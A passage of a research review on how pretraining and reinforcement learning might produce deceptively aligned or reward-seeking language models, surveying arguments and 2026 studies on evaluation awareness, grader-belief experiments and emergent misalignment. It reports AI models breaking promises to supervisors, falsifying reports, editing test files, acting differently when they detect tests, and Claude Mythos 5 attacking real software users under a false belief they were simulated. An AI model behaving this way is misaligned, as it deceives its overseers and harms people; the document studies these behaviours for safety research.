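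If pretraining produced an internally aligned model, its final goal might be to predict text well. Suppose fine-tuning then rewards human approval. Xu estimates that replacing the old goal with the new one is about as hard as learning the new one from scratch. But the model already understands approval from its pretraining data, so it can use that understanding to earn reward without changing its goal. Deception is more likely when the two objectives are further apart and when the model is already closer to being capable of it.

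Gradient descent has to move a corrigibly aligned model's pointer from the pretraining objective to the new one. A deceptive model also needs a pointer to the new objective, so that it can imitate pursuing it, but it can build that pointer while it runs. Xu argues that gradient descent applies roughly constant optimization power throughout training, while the model's own power grows. A model that is already capable when fine-tuning begins therefore has a head start over one trained from scratch in building this pointer. Xu acknowledges that a detailed world model also helps alignment by giving gradient descent something to point to from the beginning, but gives this little weight because deception can't begin without one either.

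If the model was already deceptive during pretraining, it understands most of its situation and probably expected to be fine-tuned. It only has to learn which behavior the new training rewards, so Xu considers it overwhelmingly likely to stay deceptive.

Xu's argument weakens if pretraining produces only an imperfect version of one of the three kinds, and does not apply if it produces something else. Xu compares models that end up equally capable, but expects that training directly on the final task would usually produce a weaker model, for lack of data. Xu also allows that pretraining could still be good for alignment overall.

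The most damaging objection came from a commenter on Xu's essay, who denied that language models optimize for low perplexity, a measure of prediction error, when they run. A model that is writing its own text has no correct next token to compare its output with, so its prediction error is undefined. The commenter thought training instead produces a bundle of heuristics whose outputs resemble human text. This seems right, and it fits the experiments on rhyming, where the target of a model's planning changed with the text. If a model has no lasting goal of predicting well, it has no reason to protect its predictive ability from fine-tuning for the sake of that goal.

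The commenter acknowledged that the argument might apply to a model trained with reinforcement learning on one task and then on another. Developers often train models in several stages after pretraining, so an early stage of reinforcement learning could have the role that Xu gives to pretraining.

The argument also doesn't require the model to scheme within its activations. In the online discussion *Deceptive Alignment and Homuncularity*, one participant asks what observations make a goal-pursuing agent inside a single run of the network likely enough to consider. The participant accepts that agency could well come from scaffolding, software that runs a model repeatedly and feeds its outputs back in. A model that writes down its reasoning has more time to work out a new objective, but its trainers also have a chance to read what it writes.

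### Wheaton's argument: the goal is understood before there is anything to hide

Wheaton names four properties that deceptive alignment requires. The model has to pursue goals, and at least one goal has to extend beyond the current training episode, since otherwise the model would gain nothing by waiting. It has to understand the intended goal well enough to act as if it were pursuing that goal. It needs situational awareness, including of how its present behavior affects later changes to its weights. Wheaton argues that these properties are unlikely to develop in the order that deception requires.

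He assumes that developers pretrain a model on text, then train it with human feedback on many kinds of tasks, using prompts that describe what it should do. The intended goal is to follow directions within ethical limits.

According to Wheaton, pretraining should produce neither long-term goals nor situational awareness. Pretraining scores each token separately, so a model never gains by predicting one token badly in order to do better on a later one. Most internet text doesn't describe the model being trained on it. Each property leads to deception only if the other is present, so a small weight change that adds a little of only one would bring no benefit.

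Fine-tuning would then begin with a model that understands directions and ethical limits but has no long-term goal to protect. Training would only have to make acting on this understanding the model's goal. Wheaton thinks this is much simpler than creating a separate goal and a reason to conceal it.

The model's understanding of the intended goal doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose its idea of the ethical limits is slightly wrong, and its goal is to respect them as it understands them. It can't exploit the difference between its goal and the intended one, because it doesn't know the difference exists. When the mistake lowers its reward, training corrects the idea, which also improves the goal. A model whose goal is to make paperclips could use the same mistaken idea to please its trainers, but correcting the idea would make it better at pleasing them without changing its goal.

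If the model became goal-directed too early, Wheaton expects its goals would be short-term at first. Training would then include cases in which a model with the wrong goal behaves differently from an aligned one. These cases would push the model's goal toward the intended one until it had a reason to hide the difference.

The estimate of less than 1% covers only deceptive alignment. Wheaton sets aside models that optimize directly for reward, although he says they could become dangerous too. The estimate could therefore be right even if reinforcement learning regularly produced reward-seeking models.

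### Does an objective exist before fine-tuning begins?

Xu and Wheaton agree that a pretrained model understands a good deal about what people want. But in Xu's argument the model also already has a final goal and will defend it, while in Wheaton's it has at most a short-sighted tendency to predict the next token.

The two-strategy model from earlier shows why the order matters. Here, one strategy is an aligned motive and the other is a wrong one. As long as the wrong motive leads to visibly worse behavior, the aligned one gets more reward and its log-odds rise. Once the AI starts hiding the wrong motive, both get the same reward, so $D = 0$ and the log-odds stay at the value they had reached.

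Deception could even earn slightly more reward if the aligned motive is still somewhat clumsy. Suppose the deceptive motive starts with a probability of 1% and earns 0.01 more reward. Under the softmax gradient, it would take about 5,400 units of time to become the more likely of the two, over ten times as long as the one-in-a-thousand strategy with a margin of 1. A head start for the aligned motive therefore lasts a long time but eventually ends.

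The evidence on when dispositions form is mixed. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) followed 29 families of models and recorded the questions on which each model gave up its answer after a user stated the opposite opinion. On a scale where the released model's pattern of giving in scores 1, the median pretrained model scored 0.03. In two model families with public intermediate versions, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, brought the score to between 0.39 and 0.89. Training on pairs of better and worse answers brought it to between 0.78 and 0.97, and reinforcement learning then usually changed it little. This pattern forms after pretraining, as Wheaton would expect of goals, but giving in to users is a habit, not a long-term goal.

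Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Pretraining* that pretraining can have a lasting influence on more relevant choices. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. Then they asked each model, as an AI assistant, to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in situations involving deception, shutdown or power. In one question, the model designs its successor and can secretly make it loyal to the model's values.

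| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, main questions | Misaligned choices, questions on other material |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary amount plus stories of misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary amount plus stories of aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1% of the training text. All models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and training on answer pairs. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model pretrained with stories of aligned AI chose the misaligned action in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. The model pretrained with stories of misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one, so the effect of pretraining does not always keep the same direction after later training.

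These models didn't go through reinforcement learning, and choosing between two written options doesn't establish that a model has an objective it would defend. Still, the results suggest a starting point that neither argument describes. A pretrained model has no evident goal of its own, but its expectations about how an AI behaves make some motives more likely than others before it receives any reward. Human writing also contains many long-term plans and many employees who flatter a boss they dislike. A model that learns to continue such writing can imitate characters with all four of Wheaton's properties, even if it has none of them itself.

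### What current models know about their situation

Situational awareness is partly general knowledge about how developers train AI and partly the knowledge that this currently applies to the model itself. Pretraining evidently provides the general part. When Tice and colleagues removed text about AI and about hostile nonhuman intelligences, their filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. The filter probably caught some irrelevant text, but understanding machine learning helps a model predict many of the flagged documents. Wheaton's claim that there is nothing to gain from such knowledge therefore does not hold for today's data.

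A model's knowledge about itself is harder to measure. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for one piece of it in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters: the difference between a test and ordinary use. They compared activations for 16 pairs of prompts, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and used the average difference as a probe. They then checked whether the probe could tell real conversations from questions in a test of honesty. In every model, the probe at the best layer ranked a random test question as more test-like than a random conversation more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

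Heidari and colleagues could examine each stage of training for the two Olmo 3 models. The probe already worked somewhat after pretraining, improved markedly with supervised fine-tuning, and changed little after that. The models rarely mentioned being tested. A judge found at least a weak sign of it in 0.9% of the larger model's answers after pretraining, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% in the final reasoning version.

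This counts against Wheaton's premise, but less than it may seem to. Test questions differ from conversations in style and subject, so a model could separate the two without representing itself at all. Pushing the activations toward the test-like side made models mention tests more often, which suggests that the direction carries some of the intended meaning. But Wheaton's definition requires a model to understand that its answer will change its weights, which is much more than recognizing a test.

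*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites earlier work finding that leading models, when asked, can tell records of tests from records of ordinary use well above chance. Adding thoughts about being tested to a model's reasoning, or removing them, also changes how often it acts covertly. Anthropic had an investigator with access to internal measurements review audits of its models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit records, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema points out that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

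A model's beliefs about its situation can also be wrong. In July 2026, during a security test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into real software, targeting people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Some apparent situational awareness may therefore be closer to a convenient excuse than to knowledge.

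Models also seem to know little about what distinguishes them from other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that deployed models lack this knowledge and notes that nothing in training selects for accurate self-knowledge. This partly supports Wheaton.

A model might make up for the gap by reasoning. In an example from *The Reasoning Trap* (2026), a model reasons that systems trained with human feedback reliably do what people prefer, that it reliably does what people prefer, and that it was therefore probably trained with human feedback. The paper presents this as a deduction, but it is a guess at the best explanation, since other kinds of training could produce the same behavior. The second step also requires the model to know how it usually behaves. But a deceptive model would hardly need such detail. It could be enough for it to know that it is a language model in training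 and roughly what its trainers reward.

### Goals that outlast the episode

Because models develop situational awareness early, Wheaton's case depends more on their developing long-term goals late. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines how training could produce a goal that extends beyond the episode, the period whose consequences affect the model's reward.

In one scenario, gradient descent makes a model's goal longer-term because the model would then start playing along with training and get more reward. Wheaton's point about tiny changes addresses this scenario, and Carlsmith shares much of the doubt. No tiny adjustment to the brain of a man who wants to spend the evening with his family would make him devote his life to the distant future. Likewise, making a short-term goal slightly longer-term wouldn't give a model a reason to deceive. Carlsmith doesn't rule the scenario out,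 because intuitions about what small steps can achieve in a model with so many weights are unreliable.

In the other scenario, the goal has no time limit from the start. Suppose a model earns reward by collecting gold coins and doesn't know that other episodes exist. Wanting coins in general and wanting coins only in this episode lead to the same behavior, so training can't favor the second. When the model later learns how its training works, only the first goal gives it a reason to protect itself. Wheaton's argument about gradients does not apply to this scenario, because training never had to reward the longer horizon.

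Training does work against such goals when they reduce reward. For example, a model given five minutes to solve a math problem will score badly if it spends them writing a letter urging humanity to solve it within the century. Developers can also offer the coin collector a chance to give up coins now for more coins later, then penalize it for accepting. But Carlsmith notes that this works reliably only before the model has situational awareness. Afterwards, the model may decline because it recognizes that accepting would lead training to change its goal. If situational awareness begins to form during pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, developers have little time to use this remedy before reinforcement learning starts.

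Wheaton expects that teaching a model very long-term goals would take episodes about as long as the goals' time horizons. Carlsmith describes a shortcut in which developers train a model to maximize a company's profit over the next year by rating each short piece of work on how much they think it will contribute. If the model comes to care about the profit and not just the ratings, it has a goal that extends far beyond the episode. Such ratings are also imprecise. A judge might see that a plan will be profitable but miss the harm it causes, so training couldn't distinguish a goal that includes avoiding the harm from one that ignores it.

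Longer episodes probably also make long-term goals somewhat more likely. Carlsmith argues that a model trained on month-long tasks gets used to thinking about distant consequences, though even these tasks don't reward it for caring about anything after the month ends. AISI (2026) observes that people increasingly use models for long tasks without supervision. Figures on the length of training episodes are scarce, but the estimate of more than a million tokens per attempt for a model like o3 suggests that episodes have grown well past a single reply. A token limit restricts how long the model works, but it doesn't teach the model to stop caring about what happens afterward.

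### What survives of each argument

Without the premise that language models want to predict well, Xu's argument no longer shows that pretraining on text favors deception. It still supports a claim about changing the objective late. Suppose developers first reward a model for passing software tests until it has a lasting aim to pass them, and then reward it for admitting when its code is faulty. If the model understands that it is being retrained, it could learn to admit faults during training long before gradient descent removes the old aim. Pretraining provides the knowledge that makes this possible, but the aim comes from the earlier rewards. The risk of deception would be lower if developers rewarded honest reports from the start.

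Wheaton's estimate of less than 1% no longer holds, because it assumed that situational awareness and long-term goals would both arrive late. Situational awareness has begun to appear early, and he did not rule out one way that long-term goals could develop. His central argument is stronger. When reinforcement learning begins, a language model already understands what its trainers want and has no evident objective of its own to defend, so the intended goal should be among the easiest for training to select.

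But the model has also learned what graders tend to approve of, and training can just as easily make that its objective. If a grader gives high marks to a confident wrong answer, a model that aims for high marks gets more reward than one that aims to follow its instructions. The mechanism Wheaton relies on would then strengthen reward-seeking.

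## What has been measured about the motives reinforcement learning strengthens

A model that writes good code to please its grader can earn the same reward as one that writes it to help its user, but training may still strengthen one motive more than the other. In 2026, researchers modeled how this could happen and tried to measure it in language models.

*Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motives" to mean high-level features inside a model that lie between its input and the features that select each token. Motives in this sense need not involve any feeling. Reward can only affect motives that come up while the model explores, so a motive's starting probability matters, just as a strategy's does.

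### Two motives with the same reward

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) extends the softmax model from strategies to motives. The simulated AI acts on one of three motives. The ineffective motive usually fails at the training task. The aligned and misaligned motives succeed equally often in training, but only the aligned one keeps succeeding in new situations.

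Let $p_a$ and $p_m$ be the probabilities of the aligned and misaligned motives, $R$ the average reward that either of them earns, and $\bar{R}$ the model's average reward over all three motives. The softmax gradient then gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_m} = (p_a - p_m)(R - \bar{R})$$

If the model acts only from the two successful motives, $R$ equals $\bar{R}$ and their ratio doesn't change. This was the case with the hidden wrong motive in the discussion of Wheaton's argument. But as long as some attempts come from the ineffective motive, $R$ exceeds $\bar{R}$, and the ratio shifts further toward the more common of the two successful motives.

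Suppose that the ineffective motive always fails, the other two always succeed, and the model starts with probabilities of 90% for the ineffective motive, 6% for the aligned one and 4% for the misaligned one. At first, the aligned motive produces 60% of the successes. Its share rises to 82% by the time the model succeeds in 90% of its attempts, and to 92% at a success rate of 99%. If the aligned and misaligned starting probabilities are swapped, the misaligned motive reaches the same shares. The reward curve is identical in both cases, so the reward alone could not reveal which motive had been strengthened more. Geodesic's simulated runs also looked the same in training, but only the run that began with more of the aligned motive did well in new situations.

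This effect depends on the update rule. Under the replicator equation, two motives with the same reward grow at the same rate, so their ratio never changes. Geodesic lists the effect's dependence on policy representation as an open question.

Chance also affects the outcome when training uses a limited number of rollouts. Geodesic started some runs with the two successful options equally likely, and the runs ended up favoring different options depending on which one the model happened to sample early. The results varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate.

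But motives that look equivalent may not earn exactly the same reward. A model only pretending to cooperate will occasionally defect, and Geodesic suggests that this could gradually shift credit to the honest motive, even if that motive was much rarer at first. Barzdukas and colleagues found similar dynamics in real language models, but they had trained those models to start as mixtures of policies.

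### A general motive against many narrow skills

A motive that starts out rare can still win if it is useful in many more places than its rivals. *Physics of RL* models a competition between reward-seeking and what it calls local skill, meaning habits that work in one training environment without any thought about reward. In a given environment, let $p$ be the probability that a rollout is reward-seeking, $s$ the average reward of such rollouts, and $l$ the average reward of all others. The expected reward is

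$$r = ps + (1-p)\,l$$

Reward-seeking grows while $s$ is greater than $l$. But each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, and at first nearly all rollouts use local skill. If $l$ catches up with $s$ while reward-seeking is still rare, reward-seeking stops growing. In a single environment, reward-seeking therefore becomes dominant only if local skill is slow to catch up or reward-seeking improves very quickly.

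Training on many environments changes this, because what the model learns in one can carry over to the others. If the habit of reasoning about reward carries over and skills specific to one environment do not, each additional environment speeds up the learning of only that habit.

In the two-strategy model, suppose reward-seeking earns 0.5 more reward than local skill and starts in one of 1,000 rollouts. It then needs about 1,000 units of time to take over, so it loses if local skill closes the gap after 100. Now suppose training in each environment also strengthens reward-seeking in every other environment, by a tenth as much. With 91 environments, reward-seeking grows ten times as fast, which is just enough for it to take over before the gap closes. If it starts in only one of 10,000 rollouts, it needs 991 environments. These numbers are invented, but the simulations in *Physics of RL*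 show a similar pattern. Reward-seeking needs more environments when its starting probability is lower, and the relationship is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales, even if the environments differ from one another.

The essay says its assumptions may be unrealistic. It assumes that every rollout is either reward-seeking or not, that both routes can eventually reach a perfect score, and that the effects of different environments on each other add up. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward never helps a model that does think about reward. This last assumption seems especially doubtful, since a model that has learned to program can use that skill for any purpose, but the essay notes that relaxing it would make reward-seeking more likely to win. The main result also requires reward-seeking to earn more than local skill on average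 at the start and to carry over to other environments at least as well.

One commenter wanted the model to account for the training needed to learn reward-seeking. If reward-seeking only works by drawing on local skill, using that training to improve the local skill further may be more effective.

The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic also carries over between environments but isn't a form of reward-seeking. This seems to be the most important limitation, because trying to follow instructions carries over too. Varied training should favor general motives over narrow habits. But it would favor pleasing the grader over helping the user only if the grader rewarded things the user doesn't want, or if reasoning about the grader were a better guide to a high score than reasoning about the task.

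### Traits that accompany success

Both models assume that one can sort rollouts by motive. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) start instead from any measurable trait, such as agreeing with the user or activating a certain feature in the network. They call it hitchhiking when training makes a trait more or less common even though the reward does not target it.

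Let $s(x,a)$ be the amount of the trait in answer $a$ to prompt $x$, and $T$ the average amount over all the model's answers. A training step multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor $\omega(x,a)$. The new average is therefore $\mathbb{E}[\omega s]$, taken over the old probabilities. Since the new probabilities must still add up to 1, $\omega$ has an average of 1, and the change in the trait is

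$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[\omega]\,\mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations. The full equation has a second term for cases where the same answer's score on the trait changes, which can happen if the trait is a pattern of activations.

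Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and one training step multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.1 and that of every wrong answer by 0.9. Suppose also that the model speculates about its grader in 30% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, or 20% overall. After the step, 55% of answers are right and 45% are wrong, so the model speculates in $0.55 \times 30\% + 0.45 \times 10\% = 21\%$ of them. The covariance gives the same increase of one percentage point. The reward did not depend on the speculation, and the increase would be the same whether speculating helped the model find right answers or merely tended to accompany them.

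Soubki and colleagues first tested the equation on a table of 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each, where they could calculate everything exactly. They gave some answers a trait that was correlated with quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Prompts could include a suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's own answer was correct. When at least half of the suggestions in training were correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong suggestion in a separate test. When 10% or 25% were correct, or when there were no suggestions, it ended up ignoring them. This fits the fact that, with four options, a suggestion that is right a quarter of the time carries no information. Following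 good suggestions is a way of earning reward, so the trait itself contributed to reward rather than only accompanying behavior that did. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured change.

In a third experiment, Soubki and colleagues tracked 15 features inside a 2-billion-parameter model as it trained on GSM8K. They froze the layers that produced these features, so a given answer always had the same features. Features positively correlated with reward at the start generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones became less active. Most of this change happened within the first five steps, though the model's accuracy continued to improve afterward.

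These close matches are less impressive than they look because the equation is true by definition. Calculating $\omega$ requires the updated model, so the equation can describe a change that has already happened but cannot predict the next one. The experiments do show that a limited number of samples is enough to estimate $\omega$ in a language model.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common, so that developers can address the cause. The researchers, who also include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, verified the framework on several reinforcement learning pipelines and models.

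### Changing what a model believes about its grader

One could test whether a model tries to satisfy its grader by telling it in the prompt what the grader rewards and seeing whether its behavior changes. In one such test, a version of OpenAI's o3 was asked for an odd number but also shown what looked like stray data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 4. Other models, however, recognized such prompts as tests and did what the user asked because they expected the evaluators to want that.

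In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They generated news articles, internal memos, textbooks and other documents in which a certain claim was true, and trained the models to predict the text. The documents described what graders and other parties prefer but never showed an AI acting on those preferences, so the models could not simply imitate that behavior.

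Their definition of reward-seeking covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and a deceptively aligned one that seeks it for some other purpose.

The first version of the method failed because a model attributed one party's preference to another. The model had been trained to please OpenAI's leadership, and then read that European law required a certain style of code. It inferred that the leadership would want to obey the law, so it adopted the style. A model motivated to help its users might likewise infer that they want whatever the grader rewards.

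The solution was to give two parties opposite preferences. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$, such as single quotes in code, while another party $D$ prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If $\text{rate}_f$ is the share of outputs with the feature, the gap between the copies is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

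A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference more often than the other party's. For example, if single quotes appear in 70% of outputs when the grader prefers them and 30% when the other party prefers them, the gap is 40 percentage points. For most comparisons, the researchers used the difference in log-odds instead, because a feature that appears nearly always or nearly never has little room to change.

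They applied this to four versions of o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted only capabilities and included no safety training. The parties were a grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. The features were three coding style choices that hardly matter in themselves. To cover six pairs of parties and two directions for each feature, they trained 36 copies of each version, each copy on about 20 million tokens of documents.

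The gap in the grader's favor, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later models had not just become more responsive to authority in general. The increase was clear on short programming problems but mixed in two of the four main tests. Højmark and colleagues also checked whether the gap grew because later versions had absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither explained the increase.

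Another experiment tested honesty when it conflicted with completing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
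|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 |
| Late | 87 | 9 |

Believing that the grader rewards completion about doubled the odds that the early version would break a promise, and multiplied them by about 68 for the late version. The late version was also much more sensitive to these beliefs than the early one in a second test, where it could falsify reports to regulators.

A comment on *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* interprets o3 differently, as a model that wants to solve the task in certain kinds of coding problem and has no interest in reward as such. The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, which fits this interpretation. But a drive to complete tasks cannot explain the choice of quotation marks, or why the rate of broken promises fell to 9% when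 the grader was said to reward honesty and the leadership to reward completion. These experiments did not test the commenter's other claim, that o3 would not tamper with its own reward if it could.

### Does the grader gap measure what it should?

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, users or the leadership, respectively. On short programming problems, the method identified the right party every time. The model trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 percentage points in one style choice. On the three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which moved the model toward users but did not fully overcome the original model's preference for the grader.

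A second check used two models that Redwood Research had trained to pass coding tests by any means. Both had learned to edit the test files. The average grader gap on one style choice rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in the gpt-oss-120b version and from 2 to 15 in the Kimi K2.5 version. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b became more strongly reward-seeking. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models had apparently learned something broader than that behavior.

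Cheating is different from seeking reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, December 2026) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that spins in circles to collect points, exploiting its reward without having any concept of a reward. By contrast, a model that considers faking a test result but refrains because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward, even though it behaves as intended.

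The main results come from a single training run, mostly on short tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways, which the researchers did not check broadly. If the documents about one party were more convincing than those about another, that could distort the size of a gap, but it would not explain why the gap grew between versions trained on the same documents.

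### An attempt to find the same effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports that an attempt to repeat the experiment, made during a course, did not reproduce the effect. The attempt used Olmo 3, an open model whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The two results come from different models, and the training runs differ in several ways. OpenAI's run was part of developing a leading commercial model. According to *OlmoRL / GRPO*, an unofficial summary, Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts from four domains. If OpenAI's training was longer and more varied, as seems likely, *Physics of RL* would predict more reward-seeking in o3. But this explanation was devised after the results were known, and nobody has yet tested it by varying the diversity of training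 on a real model.

The models may also have differed before reinforcement learning began. Olmo 3 had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and training on pairs of better and worse answers. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the model very rarely mentioned that it might be in a test during pretraining. The rate rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with the training on answer pairs and rose again with reinforcement learning. In the version with 32 billion parameters, about three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate. If vigji's result is right, reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more aware of tests without making it follow the grader.

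It is also possible that the method did not work on Olmo 3. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training procedure many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a failure to find reward-seeking in a new model could be due to the setup. Models sometimes answered direct questions about the documents correctly but did not use the information when writing code. vigji trained adapters, small sets of added weights, while Højmark and colleagues retrained all the weights of o3. That difference alone is unlikely to explain the result, because adapters were enough to reveal large gaps in gpt-oss-120b.

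The attempt on Olmo 3 is therefore weak evidence against the o3 result, but it is a good reason not to assume that every reinforcement learning run produces reward-seeking. A useful next step would be to train Olmo 3 to cheat and then apply the same documents. If the grader gap still did not grow, the problem would probably be the method.

### Supplying knowledge of cheating before the rewards

In these experiments, the models had to discover what their graders would accept. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) instead gave their models knowledge of reward hacking before applying reinforcement learning. In the two-strategy model, this raises the starting probability of cheating, so cheating turns up sooner in training.

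According to Højmark and colleagues, training that rewarded open cheating also made models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. One explanation is that when a model knows its developers don't want it to cheat but is rewarded for cheating anyway, it learns to treat the grader's approval and the real task as separate goals. Pretraining makes this possible by giving the model a concept of what its developers want, without which it could not tell the two goals apart.

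The effect of a countermeasure called inoculation prompting supports this explanation. Developers tell the model during training that the cheating is acceptable, so their instructions more closely match what they reward. The model can then learn the same trick with less misalignment elsewhere, though the method doesn't eliminate it. What the model learns about its motives thus depends partly on how it understands the situation in which it earned the reward.

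*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports similar effects in open models, including an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers taught the models how to cheat, either in the prompt or through training on documents. The prompts produced the more extreme examples, but some of the models trained on documents gave misaligned answers more often overall. The Olmo model was one of the most misaligned. An Olmo model can evidently pick up bad motives from reinforcement learning if it knows how to cheat and cheating is rewarded. If vigji's result holds, the difference may come more from what the rewards allowed and what the model knew beforehand than from how much reinforcement learning it received.

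### Following a grader and searching for what it rewards

Nobody had isolated a represented objective in the Sokoban network and exchanged it for another. The grader experiments come close to doing this. In the late version of o3, changing a belief about the grader redirected behavior in tests where the documents gave no example to copy. It seems that pretraining supplied the concept of a grader, reinforcement learning connected behavior to it, and the documents then changed what the concept contained. Changing the concept takes much less training than learning a new objective from rewards. The arrangement also resembles one Demski described, in which a system represents its objective separately from the rest of its world model and combines the two.

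There is some evidence of such a representation inside another model. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder, and that this distinction grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers steered the activations against its representation of the grader, the model's behavior changed and it earned less reward.

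None of this requires search. A model that believes the grader likes single quotes can write them without generating alternatives or predicting their results. A commenter on *Physics of RL* similarly distinguished whether an AI plans ahead from whether it treats its reward process as part of the world it can influence. An AI can do either without the other. For example, it might stumble on a way to tamper with its reward and repeat it because it worked, without any planning. Another AI might plan carefully toward a badly chosen target and never think about the reward process.

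The experiment with the broken promise gives slightly more evidence of search. In one rollout, the late version of o3 considered honestly reporting that it could not complete the task. It predicted that the unit tests would then fail and the grader would mark this as a failure, so it decided to make the promise and break it. The text contains an alternative, a prediction of its consequences and an evaluation by the grader's standard, which are the parts of a search. But the researchers selected this example, and they note that such reasoning often does not correspond clearly to the final action. They did not test whether changing the written prediction would have changed the decision.

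A stronger test would use a preference that no single habit can satisfy. Researchers could train a model on documents saying that the grader rewards an unusual final position in a puzzle, while the user wants a different one. Reaching the grader's position would take several moves, some of which look bad at first. If the model planned a route to whichever position it believed the grader rewarded, and did worse when researchers corrupted its predictions along the route, it would be using search to pursue an objective that they had given it as a belief about the grader.
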